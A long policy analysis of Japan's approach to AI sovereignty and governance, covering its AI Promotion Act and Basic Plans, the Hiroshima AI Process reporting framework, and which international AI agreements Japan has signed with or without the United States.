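The party's white paper argues that Japan should be able to see and compare what different AI models maximise and which values they prioritise, so that it keeps a choice between them. If an American project built the only AGI, Japan would have no competing model to switch to if it were dissatisfied. It would need another way to exercise that choice, such as a vote on which values to train into the model.

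Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke to the LDP's AI subcommittee in March 2026 at a session on the arrival of the AGI era. In the white paper, the party asks the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit very powerful models and how to contain one that became a threat. Leading such talks would be ambitious for Japan, because its own AI law provides no power to contain a model.

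The cabinet adopted much of this in the second Basic Plan, which it approved on 14 July 2026. It now aims to "secure strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability and establish open 'AI Sovereignty.'" Strategic autonomy means avoiding excessive dependence "on any particular country or company", and "open" means that Japan will share the work with like-minded countries. From the party's list of areas for autonomy, the cabinet kept government, defence and critical infrastructure but dropped frontier research, the area that a limit on domestic training would affect most.

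The Cabinet Office also calls GENAI, the system for officials, an "embodiment of 'AI Sovereignty'" because the government can choose and run AI in it without depending too much on one company or model. Elsewhere, it describes managing several models at once as a way to keep services running. These passages concern control over the use of AI more than ownership of a model. The cabinet also wants Japan to have more "negotiating power".

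Using several models through GENAI does not protect a ministry from a decision in Washington if all of them are American. A ministry using three such models can move its work to the other two if one company raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but it loses all three at once if Washington stops the companies from serving foreign governments. It needs at least one model that American officials cannot switch off, which means a Japanese model or an open-weight one running on computers in Japan. The cabinet seems to understand this, since it wants GENAI to make active use of models developed in Japan. Such a model would also have to be good enough for the ministry's work.

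The second plan also relies on foreign AI more than its language of sovereignty suggests. Under a programme called Project YATA-Shield, the government will use "highly capable frontier AI" to find flaws in its most important computer systems before attackers do. It also wants closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers. The best models for this work are mostly American, so Japan would depend on American companies for part of its cyber defence while trying to depend on them less.

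Other changes between the two plans came from advances in the technology. The Cabinet Office writes that in six months AI had moved from helping people draft documents to making and carrying out decisions for organisations. The later plan therefore puts more weight on agentic AI, which plans and completes tasks on its own. For industry, it emphasises physical AI and "vertical AI", meaning AI built for one field, such as shipbuilding or medicine, using that field's data. The cabinet is choosing areas where Japan already has machines, factories and skilled workers, which is sensible for a country that does not expect to beat OpenAI or Anthropic at building general-purpose models.

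The idea of AI sovereignty in Japan's second plan predates the US restrictions on access to frontier models. The LDP published the idea in May 2026, the United States restricted access in June, and the cabinet approved the plan in July. The restrictions therefore did not create the idea, though they may have made it more urgent.

### The new national security documents

The government wants to put similar aims into its three main national security documents, the most senior of which is the National Security Strategy. According to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, the LDP gave broad approval to the economic security sections on 25 November 2026. The government will promise to rely less on foreign AI and increase Japan's strategic indispensability, and will declare that Japan should become the leading AI nation after the United States and China.

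A government that aims for third place has accepted that Japan will not match American AI, so it might be more willing to take a junior position in an American project. But third place is still ambitious, since it means beating every country except the two leaders, and the government would also want to come out of the project with an AI industry of its own. A strict limit on domestic training could make third place impossible, or at least meaningless.

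The drafters treat dependence on China differently. The draft strategy calls for "collective resilience", which is meant to reduce reliance on China for minerals, energy and food by working with allies and other partners, according to The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026). Japan also plans to develop AI and quantum technology jointly with other countries, as the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported from Japanese accounts of the draft. The government therefore hopes to reduce one kind of dependence by working more closely with the countries on which it depends for AI. These aims are consistent if joint development gives Japan skills and rights that a customer would not get. If it only gives Japan earlier access to American products, it will increase Japan's dependence on the United States while the government tries to reduce its dependence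 on China.

By 5 December 2026, the government had not adopted the documents. It aimed to decide in mid-December, according to Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. China News Service (2026), citing Japanese media, reported that on 1 December an LDP panel was still arguing about whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and that the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, agreed that almost ¥60 trillion for defence over five years would not be enough. Neither issue concerns AI, so the AI passages will probably survive, but their wording could still change.

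The Ministry of Defence has moved faster, publishing a new policy on military AI, the Defence AI Vision, on 27 November. *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ministry wants its AI to work with the systems of allies and like-minded countries, while Japan keeps its own power to make decisions and manage critical data. The ministry also wants to avoid relying too heavily on one product or supplier, and it insists that humans "bear ultimate command and responsibility".

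The Vision comes closest of these texts to setting terms for sharing AI with the United States. Japan would connect its systems to American ones but would not hand over its most important data or let an ally's AI make its decisions. An AGI project could meet those conditions for ordinary military work by giving Japan a copy of the model to run on its own computers. The conditions would be much harder to meet if the model ran only in American data centres, because Japan would then have to send its data there or do without the model.

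### Why the law is so light

Japan's light regulation has two plausible explanations, with different implications for a negotiation. Tokyo may have kept its rules weak to please Washington, since strict rules would mainly target American technology companies. Or it may have had its own reasons, chiefly to get Japanese companies to use AI.

The timing seems at first to support the American explanation. The Diet passed the Act four months after President Trump returned to office, while Japan was trying to negotiate lower American tariffs. A law with heavy fines for American companies could have made those talks harder.

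But the law's origins go back to the spring of 2023, when the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published its first AI white paper and was already promising to make Japan the most AI-friendly society in the world. Members of the party's working group then drafted a "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act", which the LDP describes as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act. The party's 2024 white paper set out some of the same ideas. All of this happened under President Biden, whose administration was itself requiring American developers to report on their most powerful models. Japan has governed AI through principles and guidelines since at least 2019, when the government issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

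Official accounts also give a domestic motive for the Act. AISI's factsheet says Japan passed it because the country was late in developing and using AI and many of its people were worried about the risks. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office admits that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment, despite two years of AI-friendly policy.

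The regulatory reform talks of 2026 have the same purpose. The cabinet told a reorganised digital reform council to work with the AI Strategic Headquarters and the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council on a fundamental review of the laws and guidelines that affect AI. A new team in the Cabinet Secretariat will coordinate the ministries. Many Japanese rules assume that a person fills in the form, checks it and is responsible for any errors, and the LDP wants to revise such rules so that AI can do more of the work. American companies would benefit because they sell much of the AI, but so would small Japanese manufacturers with too few clerks.

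In 2026 the Diet passed the data bill that the digital minister had defended with the warning about an "AI colony". Companies no longer always need a person's consent to receive personal data from others if they use it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The law also sets penalties for companies that break these conditions. Japan is evidently willing to punish companies over AI when it wants the public to accept a looser rule.

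The timing of one change in Japan's plans still favours the American explanation. The party's 2024 proposals included a duty on operators of especially important AI to submit safety reports. The 2025 Act has no such duty, and in January of that year President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the American reporting rules. Japan may have dropped the duty in deference to Washington, but ministers who feared that Japanese companies were falling behind would have had a reason to drop it anyway.

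The LDP's May 2026 call for penalties suggests otherwise. Penalties for ignoring Japanese officials could easily fall on American companies, and the party proposed them while President Trump was in office. The cabinet was more cautious. In July it promised to "proactively and continuously review" the Act but did not mention penalties. Its caution could come from concern about Washington, a wish to encourage AI at home, or the slowness of Japanese lawmaking.

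On balance, the domestic explanation is better. It accounts for the dates, the party's proposals and the reform talks, while the American explanation accounts mainly for the lack of a reporting duty. Washington's preferences may still help keep the law as it is. A good test would be a dispute in which a Japanese minister wanted to penalise an American AI company and the US government objected.

If Japan chose light AI rules for domestic reasons, and not as a favour to the United States, it can't expect anything in exchange for them. Strict controls on Japanese AI companies would then be a concession in an AGI negotiation, because they would go against a policy Japan chose for itself, and Japan could reasonably ask for something in return.

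### How much weight the texts can bear

These documents differ in how binding they are. The Act is law, so only the Diet can change it. The Basic Plan is a cabinet decision that the government intends to revise every year, so a promise in it might last only twelve months. The white paper is an LDP document, and the cabinet has already dropped or softened parts of it. Even the approved plan often uses verbs like "promote", "examine" and "strengthen", which a ministry can satisfy by doing very little.

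The government has kept some of its promises. According to Timewell, it planned in December 2025 to give generative AI to 100,000 public servants. By July the Cabinet Office reported that 180,000 government employees were in the programme. A ministry can give its own staff accounts without asking anyone abroad, but keeping the promise to reduce dependence on American AI takes years of spending and may annoy an ally.

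The official texts are most useful as evidence of which goals Japanese leaders consider respectable. The party, the cabinet and the Ministry of Defence all want to share technology with friendly countries while keeping control in a few vital areas. An American offer that ignored this would embarrass a Japanese prime minister who had signed the plans. The texts are much less useful for judging how much control a prime minister would give up for access to AGI, because leaders could promise both cooperation and autonomy in them without having to choose. The texts also avoid naming the United States as the country on which Japan might depend too much, so it is unclear whether they treat dependence on an ally as a danger or as an accepted part of the alliance.

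## The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's laws and plans give it little power over American AI companies, so it has also tried to influence them through international rules. Its main effort is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 while chairing the G7, whose members include the United States. The process has produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and a system for companies to report on how they follow it. G7 governments agree their texts unanimously, so Japan needed American consent for both.

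### From eight principles to a code

Japan first proposed principles for developing AI to the G7 in 2016, when Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, presented eight basic principles to G7 ministers meeting in Shikoku. The principles included keeping AI networks under human control and respecting human dignity and privacy. Takaichi said the other ministers generally supported further discussion, The Japan Times reported.

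When Japan next chaired the G7, in 2023, ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. The leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May. In October the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and promised to review both as the technology changed. In December the digital ministers placed them in a wider framework that also included principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

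The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and tells developers to take more care where the risks are greater. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the American policy group CAIDP, briefly lists the code's 11 actions. Developers should look for risks before releasing a model and for weaknesses afterwards. They should report publicly on their systems, share information with others, have a policy for managing risk and protect their systems from attack. They should also label AI-made content, put safeguards on their training data and help to write technical standards. The other two actions are to invest in safety research and to use AI on global problems.

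### How a company reports

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The resulting questionnaire, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the first round (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

A company fills in the form and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials then check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may privately ask for more information, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the company as a participant. The company is supposed to report again within twelve months.

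The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). It has more tick-boxes than the first version, separate guidance for companies that build models and those that only use them, and new questions about AI agents. One open-ended question is about who in the company decides to release a model and what evidence they need. Another is about the point at which the company considers a severe risk unreasonable, so each company still sets that threshold itself.

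The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to 19 November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both years. According to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (Hersey, 2025), Google took part in the first round, and it apparently took part in the second. Meta and xAI appear in neither. Many other participants are far from the frontier of AI, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

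A company that never reports faces no penalty. The only penalty for one that has reported is losing its listing, which can happen if it goes more than a year without reporting again, ignores a request for more information, gives false answers or acts against what it reported. Even Japanese companies don't always keep to the schedule. SoftBank reported in April 2025 and pledged in May 2026 to complete the new form, but it had no new report on the list by 19 November.

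### Anthropic's first report

A Japanese official who wants to know how well Anthropic protects its model weights from theft can consult the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The reporting form has a five-part question on this, covering how the company assesses cyber risks, limits access to unreleased weights, deals with vulnerabilities, reviews its security and watches for threats from its own staff. Anthropic answers all five parts with one sentence directing the reader to parts of its Transparency Hub, a section of its website.

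Most of the other answers are similar. The official would learn that Anthropic trains all its staff in security every year, publishes a document about each new model's capabilities and risks, and has signed an agreement with other frontier developers to share information about threats. The report itself contains no test results and doesn't state what level of danger would make the company stop or who could block a release. Some of this may be on the website, but a company can rewrite a web page at any time, which makes it hard to compare its practices from year to year.

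OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more informative. It says, for example, that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. It also says that the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements with both in August 2024 that let them examine the models. Its answer on testing does not mention Japan's institute, although Japan had started the Hiroshima process and its institute was already six months old when the agreements were signed. The 2026 form includes a yes-or-no question on whether any national institute takes part in testing, but companies do not have to name the institute.

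Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the first 24 reports were too general for outsiders to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail, although they had the staff to give more.

### The Friends Group

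Japan has also gathered support for the process outside the G7 through the Friends Group, a voluntary body of governments that endorse the spirit of the process. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched it in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66 members and 38 partner organisations, including companies.

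The group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) records that 34 members attended, nine of them at ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country to send a minister, and most of the nine governments have no frontier AI companies to influence.

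The meeting's action plan, published by the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), consists of workshops, seminars and studies that members carry out voluntarily. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that agreed to lead seminars and share information, but their entries mostly describe things they already do, such as publishing documents about their models. Japan and Singapore's ongoing comparison of the code with Southeast Asia's regional guide to AI governance could matter more in the long run. If the code and the guide became compatible, an American company would have a commercial reason to follow the code, because the same paperwork would work in a large group of markets.

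Japan also wants to host the AI Summit, a roughly annual meeting of governments and companies that Britain began in 2023. Prime Minister Takaichi told the Delhi summit in February that Japan intended to do so "at the earliest opportunity", but she gave no date (Takaichi 2026, *AI Impact Summit, Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*). A host can shape the agenda. Britain built its summit around safety, while India chose "People, Planet and Progress". Japan would probably choose "trustworthy AI", Takaichi's usual phrase, but it could not make Washington accept any commitments that followed.

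### The summit in Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the US government had restricted access to two of Anthropic's frontier models, which gave Japan and the other US partners a specific American decision to object to.

On the last day the leaders had a working lunch on AI with the heads of a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tokyo's Sakana AI. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), Takaichi spoke about Japan's leadership through the Hiroshima process, the serious risks of frontier AI, the cyber security of banks and power grids, and the plan to host a summit. The summary does not mention the American restrictions. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was blunter, arguing that wider access was in Washington's own interest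 because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Japan chose not to make this point publicly, though Takaichi may have made it in private.

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them devoted to AI in general. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier models, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and the group's cyber experts to share more information. They do not mention the Hiroshima process there. To address the dispute over access, they discussed a new "trusted partners" scheme under which chosen countries or companies could use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron (2026),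 in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, also announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier AI. The Hiroshima process, which already has a code, a reporting system and 66 supporters, might have seemed the natural place for that work.

The process had done better three weeks earlier, when the G7's digital ministers, with the United States present, praised the new reporting form and called the process an important platform, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that AI's energy impact was a sticking point with the Americans at the same meeting, and that the final text covers only how much energy AI consumes. So the Trump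 administration does bargain over the wording of these declarations, and it probably accepted the Hiroshima passages because they placed no burden on the United States.

### Influence over American developers

The best evidence that Japan has influenced American developers is that several of them take part. OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered the questions twice, though no law requires them to. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that companies told the organisers they had benefited internally. A company writing its report can discover, for example, that nobody is in charge of some risk. Customers and journalists can also quote a published answer if the company later behaves differently.

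But a voluntary report is not binding. A developer could describe a safety policy in its report and drop it a month later, and the worst the OECD could do is remove the company from a web page. It is also doubtful that the ideas in the code came from Japan. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American developer Inflection AI, praised the code for building on promises companies made at the White House in July 2023. On this account, Japan helped to spread American commitments to other countries. European law may also have had more effect than the code, since Hersey noted that companies emphasised EU legislation when they explained what shaped their AI governance. This would make sense if companies pay most attention to rules that carry fines.

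Defenders of the process can answer that binding rules were never available. A US administration that bargains over a sentence about energy was unlikely to accept fines for leading American companies, and a stricter code without the United States would have missed most frontier developers. Voluntary norms can also become binding later. Japan's AI Promotion Act already requires the government to base its guidelines on international norms, and another country could write the same norms into binding law.

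The reports could also gain some force without a treaty. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group take good reports into account when they buy AI, and that companies disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked. Japan could start with the AI it buys for its own officials. Companies would probably resist. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participants heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Without a ranking, companies risk little by taking part, which helps explain why so many do.

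The Hiroshima AI Process has led some American companies to publish slightly more information, or at least to publish the same information in one more place. There is little sign that it has changed what they build or when they release it.

### A voice in American decisions

In an AGI project Japan would have to influence the US government, and there is even less evidence that the Hiroshima process helps it do that. There is no public case in which the process changed an American government decision. Its code is for organisations that develop AI and does not require a government to consult its allies before restricting a model. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the June 2026 restrictions came without advance notice. Diplomacy is often private, so Japan may have had unreported influence. But if the process had given Japan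 a reliable way to be heard in Washington, June was the time to use it, and Japan's public account of the summit gives no sign that it did.

Japan had more success in Intelsat, where it helped loosen American control, but Intelsat's members had votes and the promise of a second negotiation. The Hiroshima process gives Japan neither. Within the G7, Japan can refuse to approve a text, which is more formal power than its small share in Forethought's consortium would give it. But refusing would not stop the United States from releasing a model or keeping one to itself.

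The process could still help Japan negotiate with Washington. The 2026 questionnaire covers much of what a junior partner would need to know about an AGI: who can approve its release, what evidence they must see, which outsiders have tested it and what happens after an accident. Japan could ask for a right to the same information in the project's founding agreement, and have its own safety institute check the answers. American officials would find it hard to call the questions unreasonable, because their government has praised the form and American companies have filled it in.

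It is less clear how hard Japan would press for such a right. Takaichi has promoted rules for AI since 2016, and the process has survived changes of leader in both Tokyo and Washington, so Japan's interest in shaping norms is clearly lasting. But writing voluntary rules never forced Japan to choose between the rules and American goodwill. A government that sincerely supports a code of conduct may still stop raising it when its ally offers access to AGI. Japan's choices about which agreements to sign are better evidence of how hard it would press, particularly when the US did not join.

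## Which AI agreements Japan signs and which it leaves unsigned

Between October 2025 and early December 2026, Japan made five new technology agreements with the United States and reaffirmed an older one on investment. It also made several with other countries, without the United States. In the same period, two groups of governments called for stricter control of frontier models, and the United States joined neither. Japan was not listed as a signatory to the first appeal, in September 2026. The second appeal was made in Paris in November, and governments have published conflicting lists of its signatories.

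The evidence that Japan avoids the AI agreements the United States avoids comes from very few cases. If the pattern holds, American officials could expect little resistance from Tokyo over the rules of an AGI project.

| Date | Agreement | Japan | United States | What the parties take on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, reaffirmed in October | $550 billion investment package | Signed | Signed | Japan finances projects that the US president chooses, or risks higher tariffs |
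| 26 October 2025 | AI initiative with Southeast Asia | Joined | Not involved | Joint work on trustworthy AI |
| 28 October 2025 | Technology memorandum | Signed | Signed | Cooperation on AI, quantum computing and other fields |
| 11 December 2025 | Japan-US joint statement | Signed | Signed | Closer economic cooperation and support for Pax Silica |
| 12 December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | Signed | Signed | An effort to share technology and secure supply chains |
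| 20 December 2025 | AI partnership with Central Asia | Joined | Not involved | General cooperation |
| 16 January 2026 | AI dialogue with India | Joined | Not involved | Talks between officials |
| April 2026 | Joint statement with France | Joined | Not involved | Talks on AI safety, security and help for other countries |
| By June 2026 | Genesis Mission partnership | Signed | Signed | $1 billion of joint research |
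| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Not on the published list | Not on the published list | Nothing binding, but support for mandatory testing |
| 28 October 2026 | Declarations with Germany | Joined | Not involved | Cooperation on economic security and technology |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Lists conflict | Did not sign | Common methods of evaluation and shared warnings |
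| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Signed | Coordinated protection of AI supply chains |

Only the investment package includes a penalty for a party that refuses to go along.

### What Japan accepted from Washington

Japan agreed to the investment package in 2025 to get lower American tariffs. President Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on Japanese goods but settled for 15 percent on most of them. In return, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in American projects in semiconductors, energy, AI and other strategic industries by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term.

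The US president chooses the projects. An investment committee under the American commerce secretary recommends them after consulting a second committee, which has members from both countries. Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the president can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

The returns also favour the United States, although Japan supplies the finance. The two countries share a project's earnings equally until each has received an agreed amount, and after that the United States takes 90 percent. If the agreed amount is $10 billion each and the project earns $30 billion, Japan gets half of the first $20 billion and a tenth of the last $10 billion, or $11 billion in all, and the United States gets $19 billion.

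The package is less generous than it appears, because most of it would be loans and guarantees from state-backed lenders, which expect repayment. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said in July 2025 that only 1 or 2 percent would be equity. Even so, Japan agreed to finance projects that it can discuss but not choose, which puts it in nearly the same position as a junior partner in an AGI project.

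But Japan accepted these terms under a threat to its car exports, so they are better evidence of what it will tolerate under pressure than of what it would ask for if Washington needed its help. A bad power plant would also cost Japan only money, whereas a bad AGI agreement could leave its ministries and armed forces dependent on a system they did not control.

Japan commits to much less in the technology memorandum of 28 October 2025. It covers exports of American and Japanese AI, the protection of sensitive technology, quantum computing, fusion and space. It also links the Japan AI Safety Institute with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for work on how to measure and test AI models. This cooperation could help Japan check an AGI project's models, but the memorandum gives Japanese evaluators no right to examine any particular model.

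Pax Silica, the State Department's programme for securing AI supply chains, began that December. The day before its first summit, Japan and the United States looked ahead to jointly recruiting partners across the Indo-Pacific, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). So Tokyo offered to help expand an American initiative before anyone had signed its founding declaration.

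Japan and the United States signed that declaration the next day with Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025). The seven governments promised to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of technology shaping the AI economy, and elsewhere in the text they named frontier models as an area for partnership. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's frontier models six months later, it had promised Japan only that it would try to provide access. The declaration has no procedure for complaints, so Japan could do little under it to contest the restriction. An AGI agreement with the same wording would give Japan no more protection.

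The seven also agreed that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies". Washington presumably meant dependence on China, but Japan's second Basic Plan uses similar language about dependence on any country or company, which would include American ones. Both governments could therefore sign the sentence without agreeing on which dependencies it covered.

*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates beside the original seven signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman reported that the ten governments adopted a common framework for deciding which technologies need protection, including materials, components and manufacturing knowledge. The framework would probably cover the chip materials in which Japan is strong. Japan has its own reasons to keep those materials from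 hostile buyers. But if it coordinates its controls closely with Washington, American officials may gain some say over goods that Japan could otherwise use as leverage in negotiations with them.

Five proposed working groups would turn the declaration into practical cooperation. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the governments have not specified how the groups will do this or how much public money the United States has committed. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but this was not an appropriation from Congress. The department also offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing showed estimated funding of $0. Even the full $250 million would be less than 0.05% of what Japan has promised to invest in the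 United States.

### Agreements without Washington

Japan has also made AI agreements with India, France, Southeast Asia and Central Asia, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists in *AI Diplomacy*. The ministry hopes they will spread safe and trustworthy AI and help Japanese AI companies expand abroad. Japan also wants its work with India to increase both countries' autonomy in AI. The two governments announced their initiative in August 2025 and agreed in January 2026 to hold a regular dialogue, which first took place in Mumbai and Bengaluru that April.

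The agreement with France goes further into security. President Macron and Prime Minister Takaichi issued a joint statement in April 2026 and set up a dialogue between senior officials. Japan's defence ministry took part in the first meeting, on 19 June, where the two sides discussed military and dual-use AI and the importance of being able to keep operating AI by themselves, according to *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

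The Evian summit had ended two days earlier. Japan's public account of that summit left out the American restrictions, so Tokyo seems to find it easier to discuss its dependence on the United States with a country in the same position than with Washington. The timing alone is weak evidence of this, however, because the leaders had agreed to the dialogue in April.

Five companies from each country joined the second half of the meeting. The Japanese companies included Sakana AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, but Mistral, France's best-known model developer, was not among the French ones. If Washington cut off access, France could offer Japan expertise and diplomatic support, but not a model as good as the best American ones.

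Germany followed in October, when Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz met for about half an hour in Tokyo and issued separate declarations on economic security and advanced technology (春夏冬, 2026, *高市首相とメルツ独首相が会談 経済安保の共同宣言、重要鉱物やAIで協力*). On economic security, the two governments mainly promised to find more suppliers of critical minerals and make carmakers less dependent on rare earths. They also planned more economic security talks before the end of the year.

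Japan is clearly willing to cooperate on AI without American participation. But these agreements are a weak test of whether it would defy Washington, which has no obvious reason to object to talks with France or a partnership with Central Asia. The two appeals for control of frontier models are a better test because they directly concern American companies.

### The September Call

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed, along with the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators, and for governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution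 that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

The idea of a new institution would be enough to explain the American absence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

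Japan's absence is harder to interpret, because Tokyo does not seem to have given a public reason and the appeal stayed open for other leaders to sign later. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany were on the September list. France was also missing, though it organised its own appeal seven weeks later.

But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call and then the San Francisco Declaration in November. Washington evidently did not exclude partners for signing an appeal it had not joined itself. Japan could probably have signed the Call too without damaging the alliance, although it might not have known this in September.

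### The meeting in Paris

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Prime Minister Takaichi, who joined online, called international cooperation essential and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new dangers of advanced AI, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Loss of control means that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system.

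The resulting Paris Call is more detailed than the September one. Governments, researchers and developers promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Tokyo's Sakana AI signed, while Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk.

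Canada and the Netherlands both signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, but they published different lists of signatories, and only the Dutch list includes Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

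Japan may have signed late, since the Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch text is also closer than the Canadian one to the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Both include verification in a sentence about urgent tasks, but the Canadian text leaves verification out.

There are reasons to doubt that Japan signed, though. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, so the Dutch list can't just be the Canadian one with later signatures added. It might come from a draft that included countries the organisers expected to sign. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, and the next morning Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had not signed, though either journalist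 could have been working from the shorter list. Japan's signature is possible but unconfirmed until Tokyo or Paris clears this up.

### Does Japan avoid what Washington avoids?

Japan does not always follow Washington on AI agreements. If the Dutch list is right, Japan joined a declaration on frontier AI without the United States six days before the two countries signed another together in San Francisco. Even if the Canadian list is right, there is at least one earlier exception.

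In February 2025, governments at an AI summit in Paris issued a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. CNW (2025) lists Japan and China among the signatories. The United States and Britain did not sign, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Washington gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation of AI. Japan signed even though Shigeru Ishiba, then its prime minister, had visited Trump only days earlier and was hoping to avoid new tariffs.

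The exception is weak because the statement was mostly about principles and Japan did not stand out among the many signatories. Takaichi's government may also be more cautious than Ishiba's was.

Japan's attachment to its own forum, the Hiroshima AI Process, could explain its absence from the September Call even if Washington had no influence. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a government statement to a UN meeting, parliamentary vice-minister Onishi put the Hiroshima process first and ended with Japan's plan to host an AI summit. The September Call does not mention the Hiroshima process, and the institution it proposed might have made that process less important. The Paris Call, by contrast, lists the Hiroshima process first among the earlier efforts that had prepared the way.

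If Japan mainly wanted to promote its own forum, it would therefore have had reason to skip the September Call but sign in Paris, whereas if it mainly wanted to stay in line with Washington, it would have skipped both. The disagreement between the Canadian and Dutch lists matters because one confirmed signature would help a lot in deciding between these explanations.

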